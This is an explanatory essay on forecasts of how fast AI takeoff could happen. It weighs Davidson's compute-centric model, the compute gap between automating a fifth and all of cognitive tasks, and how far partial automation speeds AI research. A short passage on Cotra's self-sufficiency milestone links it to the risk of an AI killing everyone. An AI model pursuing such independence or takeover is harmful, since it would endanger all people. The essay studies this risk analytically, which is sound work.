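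Anyone building a model today has a popular duration to match. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 years between AI that automates all coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a takeoff at full speed between the same milestones also lasts 1.5 years. These figures are not independent evidence, and a modeller whose first result was 20 years might now recheck the inputs.

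The general shape of takeoff is less sensitive to the model's inputs than its length is. When Alexander tried different inputs on the model's website, the date changed easily, but progress nearly always accelerated sharply at some point. He could prevent this by assuming that extra researchers add almost nothing, by letting bottlenecks dominate completely, or by choosing the conservative settings throughout. He thought the first two required values that don't match what economists observe, though he noted that an economy with 100 million AI researchers would be unlike any they have studied.

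Researchers can also replace some guesses with measurements, and a single new measurement can change a forecast considerably. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, a skill that matters greatly in the AI Futures Project's model. The skill doubled with every 4.6-point gain on an index of general ability, whereas Kokotajlo's inputs had implied a doubling about every eight points. With the measured figure, better research judgement alone produced runaway progress in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. This result assumes that the skill improves as fast in real AI research as it did on the test.

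Sarma and colleagues think the field can't yet justify more confidence in its forecasts, because too few have come due for anyone to judge the forecasters' accuracy and nobody independent has validated the influential models. They advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and not to plan around a single number. For the interval, that would mean checking whether a plan works both if takeoff lasts one year and if it lasts ten.

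### Checking the 2023 assumptions

Nobody can check a forecast of the interval until both milestones have passed. But Davidson also made assumptions about the years before them, and some of these already look wrong.

The clearest case is the "wake-up" in investment, which Davidson expected around 2034. In 2023, Alexander called that date "way too conservative," though he thought the wake-up would be gradual and that spending had not yet reached a wartime scale.

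Davidson seems to have been right that after the wake-up, developers would run short of chips before money. Cotra told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that AI companies are already straining TSMC, the main maker of advanced chips, and that TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

Davidson's growth rate for computing power also looks reasonable, but he seems to have expected it too late. His estimates imply that after the wake-up, the computing power in the largest training run would grow at an instantaneous rate of about 122% a year until developers were using as large a share of the world's chips as they could. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has installed computing power doubling every six months, an instantaneous rate of 139% a year. That is a modelling assumption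 and doesn't describe a single training run, so it only hints at how fast growth has been. Still, a modeller in 2026 treats as normal a growth rate close to the one Davidson expected in the mid-2030s.

He deliberately made a cautious assumption about algorithms, that their efficiency would grow at 31% a year, although most measurements in particular fields showed it doubling every one to two years, a rate of 35% to 69%. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in 2026 suggests he was too cautious, though it covers only one company.

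Of these corrections, an early wake-up can lengthen the interval, while faster progress in algorithms shortens it. If developers are already using as large a share of the world's chips as they can when 20%-AI arrives, they have to cover all four orders of magnitude of the gap at 0.4 a year. That would take ten years without AI's help, compared with eight in the toy model. Dividing both figures by 2.5 to allow for that help gives an interval of about four years instead of three. If algorithmic efficiency also grew at 62% a year, twice Davidson's assumption, the ten years would fall to seven and a half, and the interval would be back to three.

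A third correction could matter more. Lifland and his co-authors think AI that beats top experts at nearly everything could well arrive before 2028, but fewer than a tenth of Davidson's main runs reach 100%-AI that early. If it did arrive by then, AGI would almost certainly be much easier to train than Davidson assumed, which shortens the interval in his model. Together, developments since 2023 are a reason to expect an interval somewhat below his median. But they have tested only the model's predictions about the approach to takeoff, and those could be right even if the model is wrong about how hard the last tasks are.

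### Milestones without a list of tasks

Cotra has proposed milestones that avoid counting tasks. In Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a whole sector if people, or machines, suddenly stopped working in it.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, the machines still produce something |
| Parity | Losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left |

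Farming has not even reached adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and harvesters, but these machines would produce nothing without people. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can only make a strong program worse.

Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a year. Its AI systems alone could make 10 units, and its staff alone could make 40. Losing the staff would therefore reduce annual progress by 90 units, and losing the AI would reduce it by 60. The company would have reached adequacy but not parity. The two losses add up to more than 100 because people and AI make each other more productive.

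Cotra applies the three tests to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She would not be very surprised if AI research had already reached adequacy, and she expects it to do so within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy up to one more. That puts supremacy in research about three years after adequacy. The similarity to Davidson's headline figure is a coincidence, since his median for AI research is five years.

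These milestones don't need a fixed list of tasks or wage weights, and their thresholds are less arbitrary than 20%. But they rely even more on counterfactuals. No company will dismiss its whole research staff to see how research goes without them, and Cotra admits that adequacy will be hard to recognise, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. Her dates are also personal judgements, so they don't solve the problem of guessed inputs. And since the milestones cover only the AI industry, they don't establish when AI could do a fifth of everyone else's work.

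Cotra also proposes self-sufficiency as a single, more vivid milestone. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. The AI would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips and repair the robots that did this work. She thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

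Self-sufficiency depends on both what AI can do and how widely people have deployed it. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects chipmakers and AI companies to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. The milestone is also directly relevant to the danger of an AI killing everyone, since an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too.

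Lee understands the milestone in the same way but gives completely different dates. His median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He and Cotra disagree mainly about the physical world. Lee points to Starship's delivery robots, which already worked well when he reported on them six years earlier but are still not everywhere. He argues that humanoid robots lack anything like the human hand, and that a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week can't replace a body that can work for decades. Going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots could take another 10 to 20 years. Much of what chip workers know is not written down.

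Cotra replies that software limits robots more than their bodies do, and that companies will train AI on chip workers' unwritten knowledge because it is profitable. Very capable AI might also do without large robots, perhaps by using tiny machines modelled on living cells. Lee accepts that AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests thousands might be enough.

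Most of their differences lie outside Davidson's interval, which excludes physical work except for the thinking it requires. Using self-sufficiency as the milestone avoids the fixed task list and replaces an arbitrary percentage with an outcome people can picture. But self-sufficiency is hard to observe. Cotra expects a period when AI and robots do most of the work and nobody can tell whether the few remaining people are essential. The milestone also gives a date rather than a duration, so it doesn't show how much time people would have between AI becoming very useful and becoming self-sufficient.

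Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also considers other measures of duration, including the time from AI doubling the world's cognitive output, compared with what people could do without it, to AI multiplying it by ten. This measure doesn't require a list of tasks, and it includes the work that people and AI do together. METR estimated that AI's contribution to progress at Anthropic was somewhat less than a doubling, which is perhaps the closest thing to a measurement on this scale. However, two and ten are as arbitrary as 20% and 100%, and researchers would have to estimate what people could have done without AI.

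Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Governments already publish the statistics it uses, but forecasting the result still requires guessing how much compute it will take to train AGI. In Davidson's simulations, the four-year doubling comes first in 74% of runs when the median training requirement is about 10³⁶ FLOP, and in 49% when it is about 10³¹ FLOP.

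Davidson describes the world a given number of years before 100%-AI, which removes the arbitrary starting point. The median time for chips to double in computing power per dollar is 3.1 years when full automation is ten years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about four months in the last year. People can try to measure these quantities. But the count still runs back from 100%, so the hardest tasks can distort it. In the invented example earlier, AI can already do more than 95% of tasks two years before it reaches 100%, in 2037, but less than half of them two years before it reaches 95%, in 2034.

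The description is also hard to use in advance, because nobody knows how many years are left, and the pace of progress is not a reliable guide. In the model, AI software doubles in efficiency every 1.2 years when 100%-AI is two years away. But Davidson wrote in 2023 that software was already doubling roughly every year from human effort alone, so anyone who had used his figures to estimate the date would have expected full automation in about 2025.

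## How much harder it is to automate every task than a fifth of them

Davidson's best guess for the effective compute gap is four orders of magnitude (OOMs), but he finds anything from one to eight plausible. At half an OOM a year, the toy model's average pace without help from AI, developers would need two years to cross one OOM and sixteen to cross eight. Much of the disagreement over whether takeoff will take months or decades comes from different estimates of this gap.

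### A landscape under rising water

Davidson illustrates the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) compares human abilities to a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By 1998 the water had covered the lowlands and reached the foothills. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

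In Davidson's version, the area of each region is proportional to what people earned from that work in 2020, and the water level is the effective compute in the largest training run. The gap is the vertical distance from the waterline when a fifth of the land is flooded to the highest summit. It is small if the land is all gentle hills and large if the land is mostly plain with a few high mountains.

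The difficulty of automating a task is hard to judge in advance. Language models now converse fluently, a skill Moravec would have ranked among the hardest to automate, while robots still struggle with much ordinary manual work.

### How Davidson reached four orders of magnitude

The gap must be smaller than the distance between existing AI and AGI, so it is less than nine OOMs if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson lowers this limit by roughly extrapolating AI's economic value. That value seemed to double about every two years, and the largest training run grew about tenfold in the same time. If the AI of 2022 could have added $500 billion a year, the value of 1% of cognitive tasks, then reaching 20% would take a little over four doublings and so a little over four OOMs. The largest training run had used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, so AI that can do a fifth of tasks would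 need more than 3×10²⁸, leaving a gap of less than 7.5 OOMs. Davidson did not know how reliable the market estimates behind this calculation were.

Davidson made a direct estimate by comparing how much training different tasks need. He used Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which had projected how larger versions of OpenAI's GPT models would score on a range of benchmarks. On straight-line projections, the models pass 90% on the easiest benchmark about four orders of magnitude (OOMs) before they pass it on the hardest. On S-shaped curves, the difference is about five. Davidson reduced this to three because one benchmark closely resembled the models' training and because developers had since found more efficient ways to train. He then added two OOMs, for a total of about five, because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current AI, while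 paid work varies much more.

Differences in training method can also make some tasks need far more compute than others. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, was about the same size as GPT-1 but took roughly 2×10²³ FLOP to train, compared with 10¹⁹ for GPT-1. If some jobs need AlphaStar's trial-and-error training and others need only GPT's kind, that difference alone could make the gap more than four orders of magnitude.

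Davidson also considered how quickly AI improves at a single kind of work. He guessed that AI would go from doing a fifth of language tasks to all of them after two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Each would take about 2.5 OOMs, for a total of five, or about four with more efficient training.

In the board game Go, about 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program by 300 to 700 points, so covering that gap would take four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. But employers don't pay amateurs, so the more relevant range is from just below professional level to the top, which is only about 1,400 points, or roughly one order of magnitude. Go is a single game, so this is closer to a lower limit than an estimate for the whole economy.

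Comparisons between animal brains suggest smaller gaps. Humans have about three times as many synapses (connections between nerve cells) as chimpanzees, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software", for a combined factor of roughly ten. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much computing power to train, because developers get the best results by increasing the training data along with the model. If the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to go from a fifth of tasks to all of them, the gap is about two OOMs. If training compute should instead grow like the processing a brain does while growing up, the gap is only one OOM, because chimpanzees and humans learn for similar lengths of time. The same reasoning with rats gives four to six OOMs. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, though he doesn't think it crazy that rats could do a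 fifth of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it.

He makes a similar argument from differences between people. After a few hours with the research on brain size, he concluded that a 10% larger brain might cause a gain of about 4.5 IQ points. Then:

10 times larger ≈ 24 successive increases of 10%

24 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points

Davidson thinks that going from an IQ of 45 to one of 155 would be enough to cross the gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks. He extrapolates that this would take a brain ten times larger. A model ten times larger takes 100 times the training compute, so the gap is again two OOMs. It falls to one OOM if bigger brains don't need more experience to learn from, and to half an OOM if, in addition, an IQ range of 70 to 125 is enough. Davidson rightly calls this "extrapolating heroically", because nobody's brain is ten times the size of anyone else's.

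The argument for the widest gap is that the hardest work may require training on problems that last a month instead of ten seconds, which implies a gap of more than five orders of magnitude. If the problems last a year instead of one second, the gap is about 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson gives this argument little weight because the concept is debatable, and because AI that could do a fifth of tasks might already have needed training on fairly long problems.

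The table shows his tentative conclusions and the weight he put on each kind of evidence, from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | Upper limit only | 5 |
| Weaknesses of AI in 2022 | Upper limit only | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement at one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Animal brains | About 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
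| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Length of training problems | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

A weighted average of the five numerical guesses is about 4.2 OOMs, close to his overall figure of four. But the guesses are less independent than they appear in the table. He raised the figures for brains and for single kinds of task, and added two OOMs to the benchmark figure, because paid work is more varied than any of the three. His estimate therefore depends heavily on one judgement about how unevenly AI's abilities are spread across the economy.

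### Whether ability is a single scale

Comparisons between brains are evidence about the gap only if abilities fall on a single scale and AI acquires them in the same order as animals and people. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* identifies this assumption as the main weakness of the evidence for a small gap. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head, but it can only do arithmetic. AI may likewise be able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work while remaining far worse than people at the rest.

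AI has an advantage where data is plentiful, where remembering a great deal helps, where a worker must never get tired or bored, and where checking an answer is easier than producing one. It has a disadvantage where mistakes are catastrophic, or where it has to apply skills learned in simulation to the physical world. Earlier machines also set a precedent by taking over most of the work people did in 1700 without coming close to automating everything.

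Users of the Full Takeoff Model can make the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks as large as they like, so the model does not assume that AI resembles people in this way. *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, also has AI take over a fixed set of tasks as effective compute grows, and Epoch acknowledges that this ignores differences such as that between routine and non-routine work. In an optional version, investors don't know how much compute further automation will take and must learn from results, which Epoch expects to make them invest less. Uncertainty about the gap could therefore lengthen the time from 20% to 100% automation even if the gap turned out to be small.

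Newer research has compared many AI systems on many benchmarks to test whether ability is one scale. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds, so a system that ranks high on one test usually ranks high on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores on twelve benchmarks. The four that imitate paid work or multi-step use of software did not form a separate ability.

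A single number still leaves out systems' particular strengths and weaknesses. Zhu hid the scores on one work benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. Three factors gave slightly better predictions than one with the best-fitting statistical methods, but worse predictions with some others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", for the combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, which was common in Anthropic's Claude models.

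These correlations are weak evidence for a small gap, because systems that are better at one task can tend to be better at others even if the tasks aren't equally hard. Suppose three AI systems score 70%, 80% and 90% at drafting contracts, and 1%, 2% and 3% at running a company. The scores are perfectly correlated, but AI may need many more OOMs before it can run the company. Zhu also found that release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor, as one would expect if developers keep improving everything at once.

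Existing benchmarks may not cover the work that is hardest for AI. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 language models, and warns that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

AI can also be good at one task and bad at another that looks almost identical. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, and cites an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. This unevenness could delay 20%-AI, and so narrow the gap between the two milestones, because employers who can't tell where the holes are can't readily hand over even the work AI does well. It could also delay 100%-AI, and so widen the gap, if some holes remain after AI has mastered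 everything around them.

### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

A more direct approach is to give AI many real tasks and measure how much they differ in difficulty. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves. They asked whether AI progress resembles a crashing wave, in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at one narrow group of tasks after another, or a rising tide, in which it gradually improves at all of them.

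The researchers used a language model to write realistic examples of each task, including all the information needed to do it. Five AI models, drawn from 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without changes. The researchers collected 60,845 ratings.

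| Standard | Success rate, all models | Projection for the best models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | 88–97% |
| Average worker or better (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% | 78–91% |

Judged by whether their work was minimally sufficient, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Making a task ten times as long reduced the average success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. Success varied only moderately between fields, from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress is a "rising tide", meaning that AI is improving gradually across many tasks at once.

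Their figures allow a rough estimate of the gap in difficulty between short and long tasks. At the start of the period, the best models succeeded on about 67% of six-minute tasks and 44% of five-day tasks, so the odds of success were about 2.6 times higher on the short ones. Over the next five quarters, the odds on 90-minute tasks rose by around 42% a year. At that rate, the odds would take a little under three years to rise by a factor of 2.6, so the longest tasks would reach any given success rate about three years after the shortest. If effective compute was growing by one OOM a year, the gap would be less than three OOMs of effective compute, well below the five or more that Davidson derived from the length of training problems.

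In METR's tests of AI on programming and research tasks, success falls about four times as steeply with task length as it does in Mertens and colleagues' data. With the same yearly improvement, the longest tasks would trail the shortest by about 11 years instead of three. Mertens and colleagues checked whether METR's very short tasks or errors in their own estimates of task length could explain the difference, and found both explanations unlikely. They think the kind of work probably matters more. Most of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have definite answers, while many of theirs can be done acceptably in several ways.

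The survey also leaves out many of the tasks that are hardest to automate. It includes only tasks on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time, which was 63% of the O*NET list, and has ratings for just over half of those. The AI could answer only in text of no more than 700 words. It never had to find missing information, work in other software, or deal with the same people for weeks. Minimally sufficient work is also a lower standard than the one in Davidson's definition of AGI, which compares AI with a human professional.

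Averages can also hide a wide gap between tasks. A 60% success rate could mean that AI succeeds six times out of ten at every task, or that it always succeeds at six tasks in ten and always fails at the rest. The second case would leave much more work to do, but the survey can hardly distinguish the two because it has at most ten answers per task, from models of very different ability.

Mertens and colleagues regard their projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic sped up in 2026 is a reason to doubt that the projections are an upper bound. Mertens and colleagues also expect gradual improvement to give governments several years to adapt. But if AI slowly improves at everything at once, its work on most tasks may become good enough for employers within the same few years.

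### Why jobs might become automatable together

In the survey, AI received all the information it needed for each task. In a real job, one person usually carries that information from task to task, so it can be hard to hand over only some of the work. An AI might write excellent presentations from a plan in a particular format, but someone would have to produce plans in that format. Firms can reorganise work to solve such problems, but this often takes decades, and Davidson's definition allows only a year.

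He illustrates the effect with a toy case. Suppose all work consists of 100 small tasks, and each job needs a random 90 of them. AI learns the tasks one at a time, in random order, but practical difficulties prevent anyone from automating any part of a job until AI can do at least 80 of its 90 tasks. The results are as follows.

| Small tasks AI can do | Jobs that firms can at least partly automate | Jobs that firms can fully automate |
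|---|---|---|
| 85 | under 1% | 0% |
| 87 | 12% | 0% |
| 88 | 34% | 0% |
| 89 | 71% | 0% |
| 90 | 100% | 0% |
| 98 | 100% | 1% |
| 99 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

AI can learn 85 of the 100 tasks with almost no effect on any job. After it learns five more, firms can automate most of every job, and nearly all jobs become fully automatable when AI learns the last task. This happens because any two jobs share at least 80 small tasks, so whatever holds back one job probably holds back the others.

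The practical difficulties narrow the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Without them, AI could readily do 20% of the work after learning 20 small tasks, leaving 80 to learn. With them, it must learn 88 to reach 20%, leaving only 12. If the tasks were evenly spaced over five orders of magnitude, the gap would shrink from four orders of magnitude to 0.6.

The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give some reason to expect such overlap. They break work into very small mental operations and argue that even new jobs mostly recombine old operations. Writing instructions for AI, for example, involves deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before language models existed.

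The requirement of 80 tasks out of 90 is much harder to defend. If firms could automate part of a job once AI could do half of its tasks, partial automation would begin at around 50 small tasks, and the gap would be much wider. Programmers already give AI a large share of their coding and do the rest themselves, so at least one major occupation doesn't fit the toy case. The effect also depends on how long takeoff lasts. If AI took decades to learn the remaining tasks, firms would have time to reorganise, and 20%-AI would come earlier. Davidson therefore uses the argument only to lower his estimate somewhat.

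### Whether there is a hardest task

The toy case ends when AI learns the hundredth task. Korinek and Suh consider what happens if there is no last task. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do the task. In their model, AI can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. If human work has a maximum complexity, AI eventually passes it and can then do everything. If complexity has no upper limit, AI can do a growing share of tasks but never all of them.

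Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", task complexity has no limit, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, and full automation never comes. Two others have a limit and reach full automation, one within 20 years and the other within five, the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the last, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse during the initial burst and later recover, because people are still needed for those tasks. By Davidson's measure, this could be a very long takeoff even though most of the upheaval happened near the start. Korinek and Suh assumed these durations, so the scenarios are not evidence about how long takeoff will last.

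One argument for a limit is that the human brain has finite computing power. This is convincing for Davidson's purposes, since brains already do every task on his list. However, it limits the computing power needed to *carry out* a task, while his gap concerns the amount needed to *train* an AI to do it. A brain starts with whatever evolution has built into it, and nobody knows how much training a machine would need to gain the equivalent.

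A limit that is finite but very high would have almost the same effect as no limit. Suppose that AI can do 20% of tasks, and that each further OOM of effective compute lets it do half of the tasks it still can't. It reaches 95% after four OOMs, 99% after a little over six, and 99.9% after nearly ten. The gap could therefore be four OOMs or ten, depending on how many leftover tasks one is willing to ignore.

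The Full Takeoff Model assumes the opposite pattern, with a quick finish. Davidson's evidence is mostly about the total distance and does little to show which pattern is right. The survey by Mertens and colleagues slightly supports a slow finish. If their trend continues, AI will do most text-based tasks acceptably by 2030 but won't approach perfect success at the standard of an average worker until about 2035.

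## How much partial automation speeds up AI research

Developers will get from 20%-AI to 100%-AI sooner if AI does some of the research, however large the gap between the two. Davidson's simulations suggest that this shortens the interval by a factor of about 2.5. Some forecasters expect a much larger effect and others a smaller one, mostly because they disagree about how much a laboratory gains when AI can do half the work and people still have to do the rest.

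### The gain from automating a share of the tasks

Economists who study automation often treat an economy, or a field of research, as a list of tasks that all contribute to output. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and ten equally important tasks, with ten people working on each. If AI takes over five of the tasks, all 100 researchers can split evenly across the other five, which puts 20 people on each. As long as AI keeps up on its tasks, the laboratory does twice as much of everything.

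That is the smallest gain to expect, because developers can usually run many more copies of an AI than they had employees, so output on the five automated tasks can keep rising. Each increase helps less than the last, though, because a laboratory that can write a thousand programs a day still needs someone to decide which are worth running.

The size of the extra gain depends on a *substitution parameter*, written ρ (rho), which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At ρ = 1 the tasks are perfect substitutes, and plentiful code would fully make up for a shortage of ideas. Below zero, scarce tasks hold back the rest, and they do so more strongly as ρ falls. If ρ is negative and AI automates a share x of the tasks, Davidson's formula gives this range:

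smallest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

largest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 + 1 ÷ (−ρ))

His best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent in the second line 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain at ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The largest gain requires unlimited AI work on the automated tasks. In the example laboratory, total output would be 4.6 times the original if AI did ten times as much on each of its tasks as people did on each of theirs, and 6.6 times the original if AI did a hundred times as much. Davidson expects developers to get well into the range because he assumes they would soon devote 10% to 20% of the world's computing power to AI systems doing software research.

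The speedup depends heavily on ρ. Jones and Tonetti's figure for the wider economy, an elasticity of 0.3, corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3. With that value, automating half of the tasks would raise output at most 2.7 times instead of eight, and automating three quarters would raise it about seven times instead of 64. Davidson based his value on evidence that he describes as only weakly relevant.

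The formula also describes only the immediate effect. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the pace falls back unless AI takes over more tasks or developers run more copies of it.

### From faster research to a shorter interval

At first, AI speeds up research less than hiring does. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares the two using a simplified model in which AI adds to the growth of research in proportion to the share of tasks it does. If each year effective compute doubles or triples and human research effort grows by 25%, AI contributes more than hiring once it does about a quarter of the tasks. Allowing for bottlenecks raises that share to perhaps 35%. If AI is already doing 40% of AI research when the interval begins, as Davidson thinks possible, it could contribute more than hiring from the start.

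A rough calculation gives an idea of where the factor of 2.5 comes from. Suppose that AI's share of research tasks rises steadily from 20% to 100% as developers cross the gap, and that at each point progress is faster by the smallest gain in the formula. Each step then takes a fraction 1 − x of the time that people alone would need. This fraction falls from 0.8 to zero, so it averages 0.4:

12 years × 0.4 = 4.8 years

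The Full Takeoff Model, which includes money, chips and delays, gives almost the same answer, about five years instead of 12. The agreement is partly luck, because the same calculation gives a year and a half if it uses the largest gain rather than the smallest.

The benefit also varies with how hard AGI is to train. In the hardest scenario, the interval is 15.7 years with AI's help and 63.6 without it, a ratio of about four. When Davidson instead measures the time from 20% to 100% automation of AI research tasks, the ratio is smaller, between 1.5 and 3.2 across his five scenarios, because more of that period passes at close to human speed.

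### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the time taken by the other parts of a program limits how much speeding up one part can help. Sceptics of fast takeoff apply the same reasoning to AI companies. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed for an advance, an AI that wrote code instantly would make research 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as fast. On this view, even the automated coder that the AI Futures Project treats as the start of takeoff would less than double the pace of progress.

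Davidson's formula can account for this objection. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the largest gain shrinks until it equals the smallest, and both are the gain that Amdahl's law allows. The law therefore describes research in which no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Real researchers can adjust somewhat. When code takes little effort to produce, they can try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try, or build tools that make results easier to read.

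A stronger reply is that Amdahl's law treats the automated share as fixed, while the argument for fast takeoff depends on that share growing. Even under the law, research can go up to twice as fast when AI does half of the tasks, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each doubling of the total research done so far shrinks the share of AI research that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5. If that share started at 50%, one doubling would cut it to 20% and raise the limit on the speed-up from two times to five.

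The law still describes any given moment well. It explains how AI can write most of a company's code without making the company's research several times faster. But it describes the whole interval well only if AI remains unable to do some important research tasks for years.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test most ideas for better algorithms, and the larger tests occupy many chips for weeks. A company that gained a million automated researchers but no more chips would have a very long queue of experiments waiting to run. The Full Takeoff Model accounts for this limit by assigning a fixed share of the tasks in software research to physical computing power, which neither people nor AI can replace.

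In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson considers how tight this limit would be if the supply of chips stayed fixed. If researchers make an AI twice as efficient without making it more capable, each experiment on it takes half as much computing power. The chip shortage therefore gets worse only if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as many experiments as the last, which Davidson thinks unlikely.

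Making AI more capable is harder with a fixed supply of chips, because experiments on more capable systems can need as much compute as before, or more. Researchers could use less compute by testing ideas on small models, reasoning more from first principles, or predicting the outcome of a training run from its first hundred steps. Davidson would be surprised if a lack of experiments stopped progress early on, but not if it did so after software had improved about a hundredfold.

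Past data can't settle how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, because that computing power grew quickly throughout the period the data cover. Nobody has observed a field in which the number of researchers rose enormously while its computing power stayed the same. According to Tadepalli, economists' estimates range from no substitution at all to easy substitution.

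Chip research depends on equipment even more. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would speed it up about a hundredfold, but factories would then have to make the new chips before anyone could use them. Software has no such delay, since a better algorithm can run on all existing chips immediately. This is why most arguments about very fast progress concern software.

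### Many researchers working in parallel

Because researchers duplicate each other's work, the Full Takeoff Model raises research effort to the power of 0.7. A thousand times the effort therefore produces only about 126 times the progress.

The penalty makes a large difference when AI supplies huge numbers of researchers. In Davidson's calculation of what happens after AGI, 100 million copies replace 20,000 people and double the efficiency of AI software in about a month. His inputs give two weeks, which he rounds up. With the penalty applied and his other assumptions unchanged, 5,000 times as many researchers work only about 390 times as fast, so the two weeks become about six months.

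AI researchers would also have advantages that offset some of this loss. For example, they could coordinate better than people, and every one of them could be a copy of the best one. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the combined advantage at about 60 times the output of a human researcher, although it calls this a guess.

The effect of the penalty depends on the model's other inputs. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *review report of davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* found that changing the power from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation more when those inputs are conservative than when they are Davidson's best guesses.

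### When software progress accelerates by itself

Once AI does nearly all of the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which can then find even better algorithms. Whether this makes progress speed up or slow down depends on the *return to software research*, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

Progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if r is above 1. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total research ever done. Doubling it again will take twice as much work. If r is above 1, software efficiency has more than doubled during that year, so the same chips can run more than 2,000 researchers, who finish the second doubling in less than a year. If r is below 1, the chips can run fewer than 2,000, and the second doubling takes more than a year.

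The table shows how long successive doublings of software efficiency would take if the first took 12 months and r stayed constant.

| Value of r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 12 months | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3 |

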